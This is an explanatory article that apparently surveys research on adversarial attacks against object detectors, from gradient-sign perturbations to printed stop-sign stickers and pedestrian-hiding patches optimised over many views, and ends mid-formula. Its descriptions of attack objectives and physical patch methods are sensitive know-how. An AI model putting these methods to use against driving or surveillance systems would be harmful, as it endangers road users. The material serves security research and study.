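# Adversarial attacks on object detectors, and whether detectors resist physical attacks

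## What a detector computes and what counts as an attack on it

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes around the objects it finds, each with a class label ("person", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Driving software, video surveillance and medical imaging use such models. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to something in front of the camera, that makes the model miss an object, report one that is not there, or attach the wrong label.

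Researchers disagree about how well adversarial attacks on object detectors work in the physical world. In 2017 a group at the University of Illinois argued that printed adversarial patterns do not fool a detector that views them from a moving car, but other groups soon printed stop signs that did. Much of the disagreement stems from how many numbers an attacker has to control and what each side counts as a success, both of which depend on how a detector works.

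### Adversarial examples

Attacks on detectors developed from attacks on image classifiers, models that give a whole image a single label. An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the model labels correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum w·x of the n pixel values in the image x. Adding a perturbation η to the image changes the output by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the output shifts most when every pixel changes by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The shift is then εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights.

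The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the limit ε stays the same. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels holds 519,168 values. With ε at 0.007 and m at 0.01 (a made-up figure), the sum moves by about 36, although no single value changes by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size leaves the sum almost unchanged, because its contributions cancel on average.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost, a number that grows as the model with weights θ moves away from the correct label y for image x. Its gradient with respect to x gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the cost. The attack is one step in that direction:

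η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel by at most ε. An ε of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a classifier of the time, gave to a photograph.

Increasing ε does little to raise the error rate. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) reports an error rate of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet photos for any ε between 2 and 32. This is probably because the gradient describes the model only near the starting image, so one long step overshoots. Later attacks therefore take many short steps, recompute the gradient after each, and bring the image back within the ε limit if a step exceeds it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes this iterated version, projected gradient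 descent, as the de facto choice.

### From one label to a list of boxes

A classifier assumes that the image contains an object, usually cropped to fill the frame, and only chooses its label. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel, which means 369,664 labels for an image of 608 by 608 pixels. A detector must determine how many objects there are, where each one is and what each one is. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker only needs to shift the class probabilities to fool a classifier, but must also control the model's confidence that a box contains an object to fool a detector. The attacker must do this for an object that may appear at any size and anywhere in the image.

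Most detectors first produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects and then thin them out. The detector discards every box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it strongly, and repeats this with the boxes still left until every box has been kept or deleted.

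Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset sideways by 10 pixels, they share 9,000 pixels and cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With an offset of 50 pixels, it is 0.33. If non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the lower-scoring box of any pair with an IoU above 0.7, it keeps one box from the first pair and both from the second. An attacker who suppresses only the best box on an object therefore gains nothing, because the runner-up, which NMS would have deleted, takes its place.

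Developers grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box reaches a set value, often 0.5. The evaluator goes through the detections from most to least confident, tracking precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision summarises the resulting precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. The IoU requirement strongly affects the score. In *YOLO9000*, Redmon and Farhadi (2016) reported that their detector scored 44.0 at an IoU of 0.5 and 21.6 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, both on COCO, a public photo collection with 80 labelled object classes.

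A fall in mAP is a sensible measure for an attack that corrupts whole images across a dataset, but mAP changes little when an attack targets one kind of object. If the average precision for stop signs dropped from 60 to 0 while the other 79 COCO classes stayed the same, mAP would fall by 0.75 points.

### Three detector designs

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. The version in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first scales the image so that its shorter side is 600 pixels. A convolutional network, a stack of small filters that slide across the image, then condenses it into a grid of features with one position every 16 pixels in each direction, or about 60 by 40 positions for a typical picture. The first stage considers nine anchors at each position, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 per image. For each anchor, it outputs an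 objectness score (the estimated chance that the box holds an object of any kind) and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. The adjusted boxes are called region proposals, and NMS at an IoU of 0.7 leaves about 2,000 of them. The second stage takes the 300 with the highest scores, gives each a class label and adjusts its edges again.

The proposals overlap heavily by design. In training, every anchor whose IoU with a true box exceeds 0.7 counts as a hit, so several anchors learn to respond to the same object. In one of Ren's experiments, the detector reached an mAP of 55.1 per cent with the 100 best-scored proposals and still reached 44.6 with 100 drawn at random from the unscored ones. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attribute the difficulty of attacking the design to this redundancy, because proposals of different sizes and shapes cover a single object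 and the attacker has to mislead the classification in all of them. Although the design is old, *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice where accuracy matters, including in autonomous driving.

YOLO ("you only look once") drops the separate proposal stage. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, laid a grid over the image and made the cell that contains an object's centre responsible for detecting it. A single pass through the network yields all boxes and all class probabilities together. The second version, YOLO v2, is the one that many of the early physical attacks had as their target, and its output is easy to count. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so an input of 608 by 608 pixels gives a grid of 19 by 19 cells. Each cell predicts five boxes:

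19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 boxes

The detector outputs 85 numbers for each box. Four give the box's position and size, one gives the box confidence, and 80 give the probabilities of the COCO classes. With 1,805 boxes, that makes 153,425 numbers per image. The score compared with the threshold is the box confidence times the probability of the most likely class, so a box with confidence 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.9 scores 0.54. An attacker can lower the score by reducing either factor. If the confidence falls to 0.1, the score falls to 0.09, even though "stop sign" is still the most likely class.

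The number of boxes depends on the version of YOLO and the input size. At 416 by 416 pixels, YOLO v2 has 845 boxes, and YOLO v4, which uses three grids with different cell sizes, has 10,647. Attacking any one image takes less work than these totals suggest. Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022), in *YOLO*, found that usually only one or two output positions of YOLO v4, and never more than four, responded to a given object with high confidence. But when they shifted the image by a few pixels, a neighbouring position responded instead. A sign seen from a moving car moves across many cells, each with its own boxes, and a pattern has to work in all of them. The first patterns from Eykholt's group failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the picture.

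DETR, short for "detection transformer", does not need anchors or NMS. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*. It combines a convolutional network with a transformer, an architecture first developed for language, in which every element of the input can influence every other. The convolutional network again shrinks the image by a factor of 32. The transformer's encoder relates all positions in the resulting grid to one another, and its decoder then fills 100 slots in parallel. Each slot starts from its own learned vector, called an object query, and outputs either a box with a class or "no object". COCO images contain seven labelled objects on average, so most slots output "no object".

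Training prevents duplicates. For each training image, a matching algorithm pairs every true object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total error in class and box. The target for all other slots is "no object". If two slots both put a good box on the same stop sign, one is matched and the other is penalized. Carion and colleagues tested whether this was enough by putting NMS back in. NMS raised accuracy after the first decoder layer, because the slots had not yet influenced each other. It lowered accuracy slightly after the last layers, because the boxes it deleted there were correct.

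An attacker thus faces 100 candidates in DETR instead of 1,805, and because the encoder links all parts of the image, a pattern at some distance from an object can in principle affect its detection. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes DETR more vulnerable in practice. DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall and beat it on large objects, but did worse on small ones. This weakness is relevant to road signs, which are small in the image until the car is close.

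### What the attacker wants and what the attacker has

An attack on a detector has one of three goals. A hiding attack, sometimes called a disappearance or evasion attack, makes the detector miss an object that is there. A creation attack, also called an appearing attack, makes it report an object that is not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the box in place and changes its class, either to any wrong class (untargeted) or to one the attacker chooses (targeted).

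The number of boxes affects hiding, creation and mislabelling attacks differently. YOLO v2 gives each of its 1,805 boxes a stop-sign score. To hide the only sign in view, an attacker must get every score below the detection threshold, whereas creating a sign takes only one score above it. Even so, creation has not been easy so far. When Eykholt and colleagues stuck printed patterns on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video, though they had put much less work into these stickers than into their hiding attack. Mislabelling is harder than hiding because the detector must not report the true class from any box on the object and must also report the false class from at least one. The detector can also report the same object twice, for example as a stop sign and a person. In their indoor tests, Chen's group counted a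 targeted attack as successful only if the false class had the highest score of all.

A digital attack changes pixel values after the camera has recorded them, so the attacker needs access to the camera or to the data on its way to the model. A physical attack changes the object or the scene without touching the software. The pattern must still work after printing, which cannot reproduce every colour, and under changes in distance, angle and light. A change of 0.007 per pixel would probably be lost in this process, so physical attackers usually give up on invisibility and limit the area of the change instead of its strength. Eykholt's stickers were two bars on the face of the sign. Chen's group altered only the red part of theirs and left the white lettering alone so that people could still read it. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region in this way, that an attacker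 has optimised to disturb a model.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's structure and weights and can compute its outputs and gradients, which the gradient-sign step requires. The attacker can do this long before a car drives past. With black-box access, the attacker has neither weights nor gradients. Yan and Yin distinguish score-based attacks, which query the model and use the confidence values it returns, decision-based attacks, which get only the final label, and transfer attacks, which optimise a pattern on one model and use it against another. Of these three, transfer attacks are the realistic option for physical attacks on traffic, because someone with a sticker at a roadside can hardly query the software of passing cars.

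### What a success rate measures

Studies of physical attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of frames, photographs or trials in which the attack works. Besides the pattern, this rate depends on at least the confidence threshold and how often the detector misses the same object when it is unaltered.

Suppose a car films an altered stop sign for 100 frames and then repeats the drive past an ordinary one. For the altered sign, the best stop-sign score is 0.9 in 10 frames, 0.6 in 20, 0.2 in 30 and 0.05 in 40. For the ordinary sign it is 0.9 in 70 frames, 0.6 in 20, 0.2 in 8 and 0.05 in 2. These invented numbers give the following misses:

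| Threshold | Frames missed, altered sign | Frames missed, ordinary sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.80 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The sign, the film and the detector are the same in all three rows, but the hiding attack's success rate is 40, 70 and 90 per cent respectively. The rate rises by 20 points between the second and third rows even though the attack's own contribution does not increase. A creation attack instead succeeds more often at a low threshold, which lets more false boxes through.

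Published thresholds vary about as widely as those in the table. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 at a threshold of 0.1, below its default of 0.25, which made hiding harder. They tried the same videos on Faster R-CNN software with a default threshold of 0.8. Chen and colleagues also made their test stricter, lowering the threshold of their Faster R-CNN from 0.5 to 0.3. Hiding rates from these set-ups are not directly comparable.

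The definition of success can matter more than the threshold. In one of their drive-by tests, Chen and colleagues filmed a stop sign that had a pattern meant to make the detector label it a person. Over 405 frames, the detector reported a stop sign once, a person 190 times, and nothing there in the other 214 frames. The success rate is 47 per cent if the attack had to mislabel the sign as a person, 53 per cent if it had to hide the sign from any detection, and 99.8 per cent if it only had to stop the detector from reporting a stop sign.

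An ordinary sign stood beside the altered one in that test, and the detector found it in every frame, so distance and light cannot explain why it missed the altered one. The control is imperfect because the ordinary sign was probably purchased painted metal, and in any case not printed. A printed sign without the pattern would have separated the effect of the pattern from that of paper and ink. Eykholt's tables list the number of frames without a stop-sign detection but give no matching number for an unaltered sign. The recordings behind those tables ran until the sign had left the picture, so some frames show only part of it, and a reader cannot tell how many of those the detector would have missed even if the sign had been unaltered.

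Finally, whether a vehicle stops depends on how it combines detections across frames, as well as on how often the attack hides the sign. If an attack hides a stop sign in 85 per cent of 200 frames, the detector still finds it in 30. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real vehicle to go by the majority of its detections, and such a vehicle would drive on, but one that stored the first confident detection and acted on it would stop.

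## The case that detectors resist physical attacks

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at Illinois published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They believed that an adversarial pattern works from only a few distances, whereas a moving car sees a stop sign from many. They tested this on printed signs, first from two fixed distances and then from a moving car. Later that year, another group used stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The Illinois researchers ran two standard detectors on that group's images and videos, and both detected the stop signs.

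### What printing and distance do to a pattern

Earlier evidence had suggested the opposite. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) perturbed ImageNet photographs, printed them, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the results to Inception v3, the classifier they had attacked. Many of the perturbations survived, though they had done nothing to make them more robust. When they used a single gradient-sign step with an ε of 16 (on a scale of 0 to 255), the classifier mislabelled about two thirds of the photographed printouts, compared with a fifth of the unperturbed ones.

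To measure how many perturbations the camera undid, they introduced the destruction rate. It starts from the images that the model labels correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed, and gives the share of them that the model labels correctly again after printing and photographing:

destruction rate = N(clean right, perturbed wrong, photographed right) / N(clean right, perturbed wrong)

N is the number of images that meet all the conditions in the brackets. If 40 perturbed files fool the model and it classifies 30 of them correctly when they are photographed, the destruction rate is 75 per cent. A high rate is good for the defender. For randomly chosen images at an ε of 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured rates of 12.5 per cent for the single-step attack, 40 per cent for the iterated version and 72 per cent for an iterated attack that aimed at the least likely label. They attributed this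 to iterated attacks finding subtler patterns, which depend on exact pixel values and do not survive small disturbances.

These photographs didn't reproduce most road conditions. The experimenters held the phone roughly above the page, and software used markers in the corners of the sheet to restore each picture to its original size and shape, a correction that images from a car's camera don't get.

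A short calculation shows why distance should matter. Suppose a stop sign 76 cm wide spans 40 pixels in the image. Each pixel then covers 76 / 40 = 1.9 cm of the sign and records one average colour for that area. A striped pattern needs at least two pixels per period, one for the light stripe and one for the dark, so the camera loses any detail with a period under about 3.8 cm. The limit grows in proportion to distance. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, which gives a field of view of about 65 degrees in an image 1,280 pixels wide, it works out as follows:

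| Distance | Width of the sign in pixels | Finest period that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 152 | 1.0 cm |
| 10 m | 76 | 2.0 cm |
| 19 m | 40 | 3.8 cm |
| 40 m | 19 | 8.0 cm |

Detectors often shrink the image before they process it. If the software reduces it from 1,280 pixels to 416, the sign spans only 40 pixels from about 6 m away.

Fine detail computed for a close-up view will therefore vanish as the viewer moves away, but coarse patterns can survive. An octagonal sign 40 pixels wide still covers about 1,300 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can choose some 4,000 numbers. We cannot tell from this calculation whether that is enough to fool a detector.

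### Printed signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues used three attacks. One was the gradient-sign step with ε at 51, three times the largest value in Kurakin's printing tests. Another repeated the step 20 times, moving each pixel by 10 and clipping the result to the same ε. The last used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to find the perturbation R that minimises

c|R| + J(X + R, y_fool)

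where J is the cost of the model's output measured against a false target y_fool, and c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation counts. For a classifier, y_fool is a wrong label. YOLO has no single label to falsify, so the group asked for an output vector in which every number had the same value close to zero, which would mean that the detector reported nothing.

They took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car, at various distances and in various light. From 100 of these they cropped the sign, made three perturbed versions of it against YOLO, and printed the clean and perturbed crops on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m and ran YOLO on the results:

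| Print | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | | |
| Gradient-sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

The effect is clearest with the iterative attack. At 0.5 m it cut YOLO's detection rate from 65 to 29 per cent. At 1.5 m it made almost no difference, as YOLO detected 27 per cent of the attacked prints and 28 per cent of the clean ones. The destruction rate rose from 32 per cent at 0.5 m to 86 per cent at 1.5 m. YOLO detected slightly more of the L-BFGS prints than the clean ones at 1.5 m, but a gap of five prints in 100 could be due to chance.

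These destruction rates seem to follow a slightly different definition from Kurakin's. All six match whole-number counts out of 65 or 28, the numbers of clean prints that YOLO found at the two distances. If so, the iterative attack hid 44 of 65 signs at 0.5 m and 4 of 28 at 1.5 m. But the two rates cover different sets of signs, and the 28 that YOLO could still find at 1.5 m were presumably the clearest and may have been the hardest to hide at any distance. YOLO detected nearly as many attacked prints at 1.5 m (27) as at 0.5 m (29), while the number of clean prints it detected fell by more than half. Distance may have blurred the pattern, as the group concluded, or it may mainly have removed from the count the signs that the attack could hide. A print-by-print comparison could distinguish between these explanations, but the group published only totals.

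YOLO also missed most of these signs when they were unaltered. It found 30 per cent of them in the full photographs, many taken from far away, and 11 per cent in the tight crops. Both test distances were also short. If the sign fills the 21 cm width of an A4 sheet, a print at 1.5 m looks as large as a real 76 cm sign at about 5.4 m. YOLO missed 72 per cent of clean signs at that apparent size, so it is poorly suited to measuring how many more misses an attack causes.

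The attacks were weak in two ways. First, each pattern was computed from a single crop at a single size. None of the three methods optimised a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT), so patterns computed for one view unsurprisingly failed in another. Second, the attacks targeted many irrelevant outputs. Of the 85 numbers that YOLO v2 outputs for each box, only the box confidence and the stop-sign probability directly concern whether it reports a stop sign there. Pushing all 85 towards zero means that much of the optimisation goes into changing box coordinates and the probabilities of other classes. Lu and colleagues admitted that this was not an ideal attack and that it may have made their signs easier to detect. They proposed targeting only the stop-sign score in future work.

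One result in the same paper counts against the idea that attacks fade with distance. The group had trained a separate classifier on traffic signs, perturbed 30 further signs to fool it, and shown prints of them to YOLO. The gradient-sign patterns from this classifier were coarser than those made against the detector. At 0.5 m YOLO found 47 per cent of the attacked prints, against 67 per cent of the clean ones. At 1.5 m it found 7 per cent, against 30 per cent, and the destruction rate fell from 70 to 22 per cent. The sample is small, and the figures at 1.5 m represent only two attacked signs and nine clean ones, but the result is consistent with what the pixel calculation suggests for a coarse pattern. The group concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and weakens on either side of it. This claim is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because an attacker could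 try to set the best distance where it does the most harm, or widen the range around it.

### The drive and the majority vote

For the road test, the group printed clean and perturbed signs on posters, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times. A camera on the windscreen fed YOLO two frames per second. YOLO rarely got the perturbed signs wrong. It once labelled one a sports ball for two frames but otherwise detected that sign correctly, and the group attributed the mistake to low resolution and ordinary detector error. YOLO had to be closer to detect the printed signs, clean or perturbed, than to detect a real sign, because they were smaller and blurrier.

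The group reported no frame counts for the drive. At two frames per second, a car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 4 m between frames, so a pattern that worked over a stretch of 2 or 3 m could have gone unrecorded. In a separate indoor test with the camera about 20 cm from a poster, YOLO consistently reported a perturbed sign as a toilet from one viewing angle but not from others. The group called the test simple but suggested from it that angle matters as well as distance.

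Some researchers inferred that occasionally missing a sign would be harmless if the car took a rolling majority vote over recent frames. With a window of nine frames, the car would act on a sign detected in at least five, so a pattern that hid the sign in two or three would not change the result. They also expected attacks to be weak at long range, so the vote would already favour the sign by the time the car was close enough for the pattern to work.

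The vote only helps if the attack fails in most frames. If a pattern hides the sign in seven frames out of nine, the same rule discards the two correct detections. A coarse pattern like the one that did best at 1.5 m could cause this, because it would spoil the early frames the group relied on. The Illinois tests did not include a vehicle's decision software, so they did not test how real vehicles combine successive frames.

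### Stickers that fooled a classifier

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, addressed the lack of optimisation over views. These are the researchers who later put stickers on a stop sign to attack YOLO v2, but here their target was a classifier. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for the pattern δ that minimises the sum of three terms:

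λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over views i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and the first term keeps the pattern small there. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the classifier f's loss against the attacker's target label, y*, averaged over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some were real photographs taken from different distances and angles, and others were synthetic variants with altered brightness or position. The function Tᵢ distorts the pattern the way the sign is distorted in image i. To place the stickers, the researchers first computed a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it on the most sensitive regions, and then recomputed it for those regions alone.

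"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" tested altered road signs on its own two classifiers, one for 17 American signs and one trained mostly on German signs. A camera photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 m away. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and also recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made the American classifier report a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 positions, and in 84.8 per cent of the frames sampled during a drive from about 76 m away at up to 20 mph. Against the German-trained classifier, the attack succeeded from 80 per cent of positions and in 87.5 per cent of frames. On either drive, a majority vote over the sampled frames would have produced the attacker's label.

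In the classifier tests, a person had cropped each frame to the sign, but a car must find the sign itself. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, therefore ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the uncropped images and videos. Both detected every altered sign in the published images. In the videos, they detected altered signs about as well as real ones, whether a poster covered the whole sign or stickers covered parts of it. Both had trouble with small, distant signs, YOLO at shorter distances than Faster R-CNN. When Eykholt's group supplied the videos in full resolution, YOLO improved and Faster R-CNN detected even distant signs accurately.

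The Illinois group gave no detection counts, saying that the effects were too strong to need a significance test, and left readers to judge from figures and videos. The outcome is clear enough to answer their question, which was whether these particular signs fool a detector. Eykholt's group, however, had optimised the signs against small classifiers and had declared detectors out of scope. The October test therefore shows that success against a cropped-sign classifier does not carry over to YOLO or Faster R-CNN, but it leaves open how either detector would fare against a pattern designed to fool it.

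Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet produced evidence of a physical object that fools a detector, and they called the search for one an important technical challenge. They wrote, "We do not claim that detectors are necessarily immune to physical adversarial examples."

### Why a cropped sign is an easier target

They also gave four reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier that receives a neat crop.

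Detectors place their boxes inexactly. A box of exactly the right size still meets the usual IoU requirement of 0.5 when it sits a third of its width to one side. The part of the detector that assigns the label therefore has to recognise signs in many positions within the box, and the group speculated that such shifts would disrupt an adversarial pattern. Eykholt and colleagues partly tested this in a revised version of their paper by cropping images at random instead of by hand, while keeping most of the sign in the picture. The American classifier gave the target label in 70 per cent of cases on average, down from 100 with careful crops, and the German-trained one in 60 per cent, down from 80. But random cropping seldom restored the true label, as the two classifiers still failed to report a stop sign in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively. The argument about shifted boxes also applies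 better to Faster R-CNN than to YOLO, which has no separate labelling stage.

Cropping tightly around a sign removes differences in scale and slant. Both classifiers took images of 32 by 32 pixels, so a sign 200 pixels wide and a sign 40 pixels wide reached them at the same size, differing only in sharpness. Eykholt and colleagues confirmed that they had controlled each crop to match the images used in the optimisation. The objection is therefore sound, and their success rates give little evidence of how well the pattern would work at different sizes inside a detector. But this gap in the evidence doesn't show that an attack on a detector must fail. Lu and colleagues themselves allowed that a detector's own boxes may cancel much of the effect of scale and angle for a flat object such as a sign.

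The group reasoned that small images may be easier to attack because an attacker has to change fewer pixels. The classifiers took images of 1,024 pixels, almost all of them showing the sign. The version of YOLO the group described divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, or 4,096, pixels. This is the weakest of the four points, because a sticker that covers a fifth of the sign covers a fifth of its pixels at any resolution, and in Goodfellow's linear model more pixels help the attacker.

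Detectors use a sign's surroundings, which are missing from the cropped image given to a classifier. A YOLO cell, for example, uses features from much of the image, including the pole, the road and the sky. The July tests offer some evidence that this background matters, since detection of clean signs fell from 30 to 11 per cent when the group cropped it away. Cropping also changed the size of the sign in the image, so the missing background may not account for the whole drop. Someone with a sticker cannot alter the background, but the tests did not measure how far background alone can outweigh a misleading sign.

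Lu and colleagues also asked why a network's errors would persist as the viewing angle and distance change. A classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs must mislabel only a tiny part of the space of possible images, or testing would reveal more errors. A sign that fools it from every direction needs a whole family of images in that tiny part, one for each combination of two viewing angles and a distance. One possible explanation is that training on many views of each object teaches the network to treat those views alike, so it repeats its errors across views as well as its correct answers. The group considered this unproven and preferred the simpler explanation that tight crops had removed the differences between views. They thought someone was more likely to find a pattern that fools a detector occasionally, under the right circumstances, than one that works from every view.

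### What became of the distance argument

The group abandoned its position within two months of the second paper. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) printed heavily altered stop signs that Faster R-CNN often missed. They also found that nearby signs were harder to hide than distant ones, the opposite of what the majority vote had relied on.

Work on patterns that hide people has since confirmed the observation about distance but not the group's conclusion. In a 2024 conference paper, *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues noted that earlier patterns lose their effect at medium and long range and warned that this might give a "false impression" of robust detectors. They attributed the failure to the way attackers had simulated distance, by only shrinking the pattern. In the physical world, haze,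 lens and sensor blur, and the camera's sharpening and colour filters also change how a distant pattern looks. Near and far views called for different coarse shapes as well, so optimising a pattern for one made it less effective at the other.

Cheng and colleagues therefore simulated haze and camera effects, and used coarse shapes for long range and fine texture for short range. People then held a printed sheet of 72 by 50 cm in front of YOLOv5 at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. Averaged over the distances, a pattern made without these changes hid the person in 22 per cent of cases. The simulation raised this to 65 per cent, and separating coarse from fine detail raised it to 74 per cent. A random pattern hid the person in 5 per cent of cases. The pixel calculation was right about fine detail, but enough coarse detail survived at long range to hide a person.

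Patterns without such preparation still tend to lose their effect with distance. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches and found that the detector's average precision for people recovered from 60 to 85 per cent as the distance grew to 9 m. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its patch worked best at only 1 to 1.5 m.

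An attack that works only at short range can still be harmful, because a car also has to detect pedestrians in the last few metres. In the road test of *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car approached a person with an A4 patch on the chest from 20 m away. YOLOv4-tiny, a small and fast version of YOLOv4, missed the person continuously from 4 m until contact, for more than two seconds, but reliably detected the same person behind a blank sheet. The car was therefore moving at less than about 7 km/h. At 30 km/h it would cover those 4 m in half a second, too little time to stop even if it detected the person, so detections beyond 4 m would matter more.

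## The case that they do not: printed stop signs optimised over many views

The first answer to the Illinois group's July 2017 paper came within about a week, in *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post that the AI company OpenAI published on 17 July. Athalye conceded half of the argument, that ordinary adversarial images fail when the view changes. The post's example is a photograph of a cat, perturbed so that the classifier Inception v3 labels it a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restores the label "tabby cat". When a car drives at 30 km/h towards a sign 40 m away, the sign's image in the car's camera grows by that much in about a hundredth of a second.

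Athalye then optimised the perturbation to fool the classifier on many randomly rescaled copies of the picture at once, rather than just one. The result worked at all the scales Athalye wanted, even when the optimisation could change only the cat's pixels. Adding random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes to the copies produced a picture that withstood those too. According to Lu and colleagues, the cat that survived rescaling had slightly blurred fur, but the one that also survived rotation had obviously been tampered with.

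### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT). For an original image x and an attacker's target label y*, it looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

E[log P(y* | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is a random transformation, for example "rotate by 10 degrees, enlarge by 20 per cent, darken a little", from a range T that the attacker chooses in advance. E is the average over all transformations in T, and P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to the target label for the transformed image. The second term limits the change to the image. It applies the same transformation to the altered and original images and measures the distance d between them in a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive.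 The constant λ sets how much visible change the attacker will accept.

Averaging the logarithm of the target probability heavily penalises a pattern that fails badly in any view. Suppose one pattern gets a target probability of 0.99 in one view and 0.001 in another, which gives an average logarithm of −3.5. A second pattern that gets 0.6 in both views scores −0.5, so the optimisation strongly favours it. The Illinois group's July tests used patterns like the first.

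Nobody can compute the average over all transformations exactly, so the software samples a few new ones at each step, computes the gradient through each, and changes the image in the average direction. Every transformation must therefore be differentiable, meaning that the software can calculate how a small change in the image changes the classifier's input. This is easy for flat pictures. For solid objects, Athalye's group used the fact that each pixel of a rendered view is a weighted mix of pixels from the object's surface texture, so the gradient can pass back from the view to the texture.

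The flat images had to withstand scaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4 and rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way. Across 1,000 images, each tested under 1,000 random transformations, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4 per cent of the time on average. It did so 83.4 per cent of the time for 200 combinations of a simulated solid object and a target label. The group also 3D-printed a turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly.

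EOT does not guarantee that an attack will work from views outside the chosen range, and the range of distances, which matters most on a road, was narrow here. The simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the solid objects, so their apparent size varied by a factor of 1.2, whereas a sign's apparent size grows by a factor of 8 as a car goes from 40 m to 5 m. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the image. Most importantly, Inception v3 is a classifier. The turtle showed that changing the viewpoint does not destroy every adversarial pattern, but no such pattern had yet made a detector miss an object.

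### The Illinois group fools Faster R-CNN

In December 2017 the Illinois researchers did it themselves. Lu and colleagues described their result as the first successful attack on a detector, although Xie and colleagues had fooled detectors digitally earlier that year. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, took five frames from each, and computed their patterns from 12 of the videos, which makes 60 frames. In every frame they marked the eight corners of the sign by hand. The corners tell the software how the flat face of the sign maps onto the picture, so it can paint any candidate pattern A onto the sign, adjust it to the light in that frame, and run Faster R-CNN on the result. The pattern should minimise

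Φ(A) = (1/N) Σᵢ max φ(b), the maximum being over the boxes b in frame i

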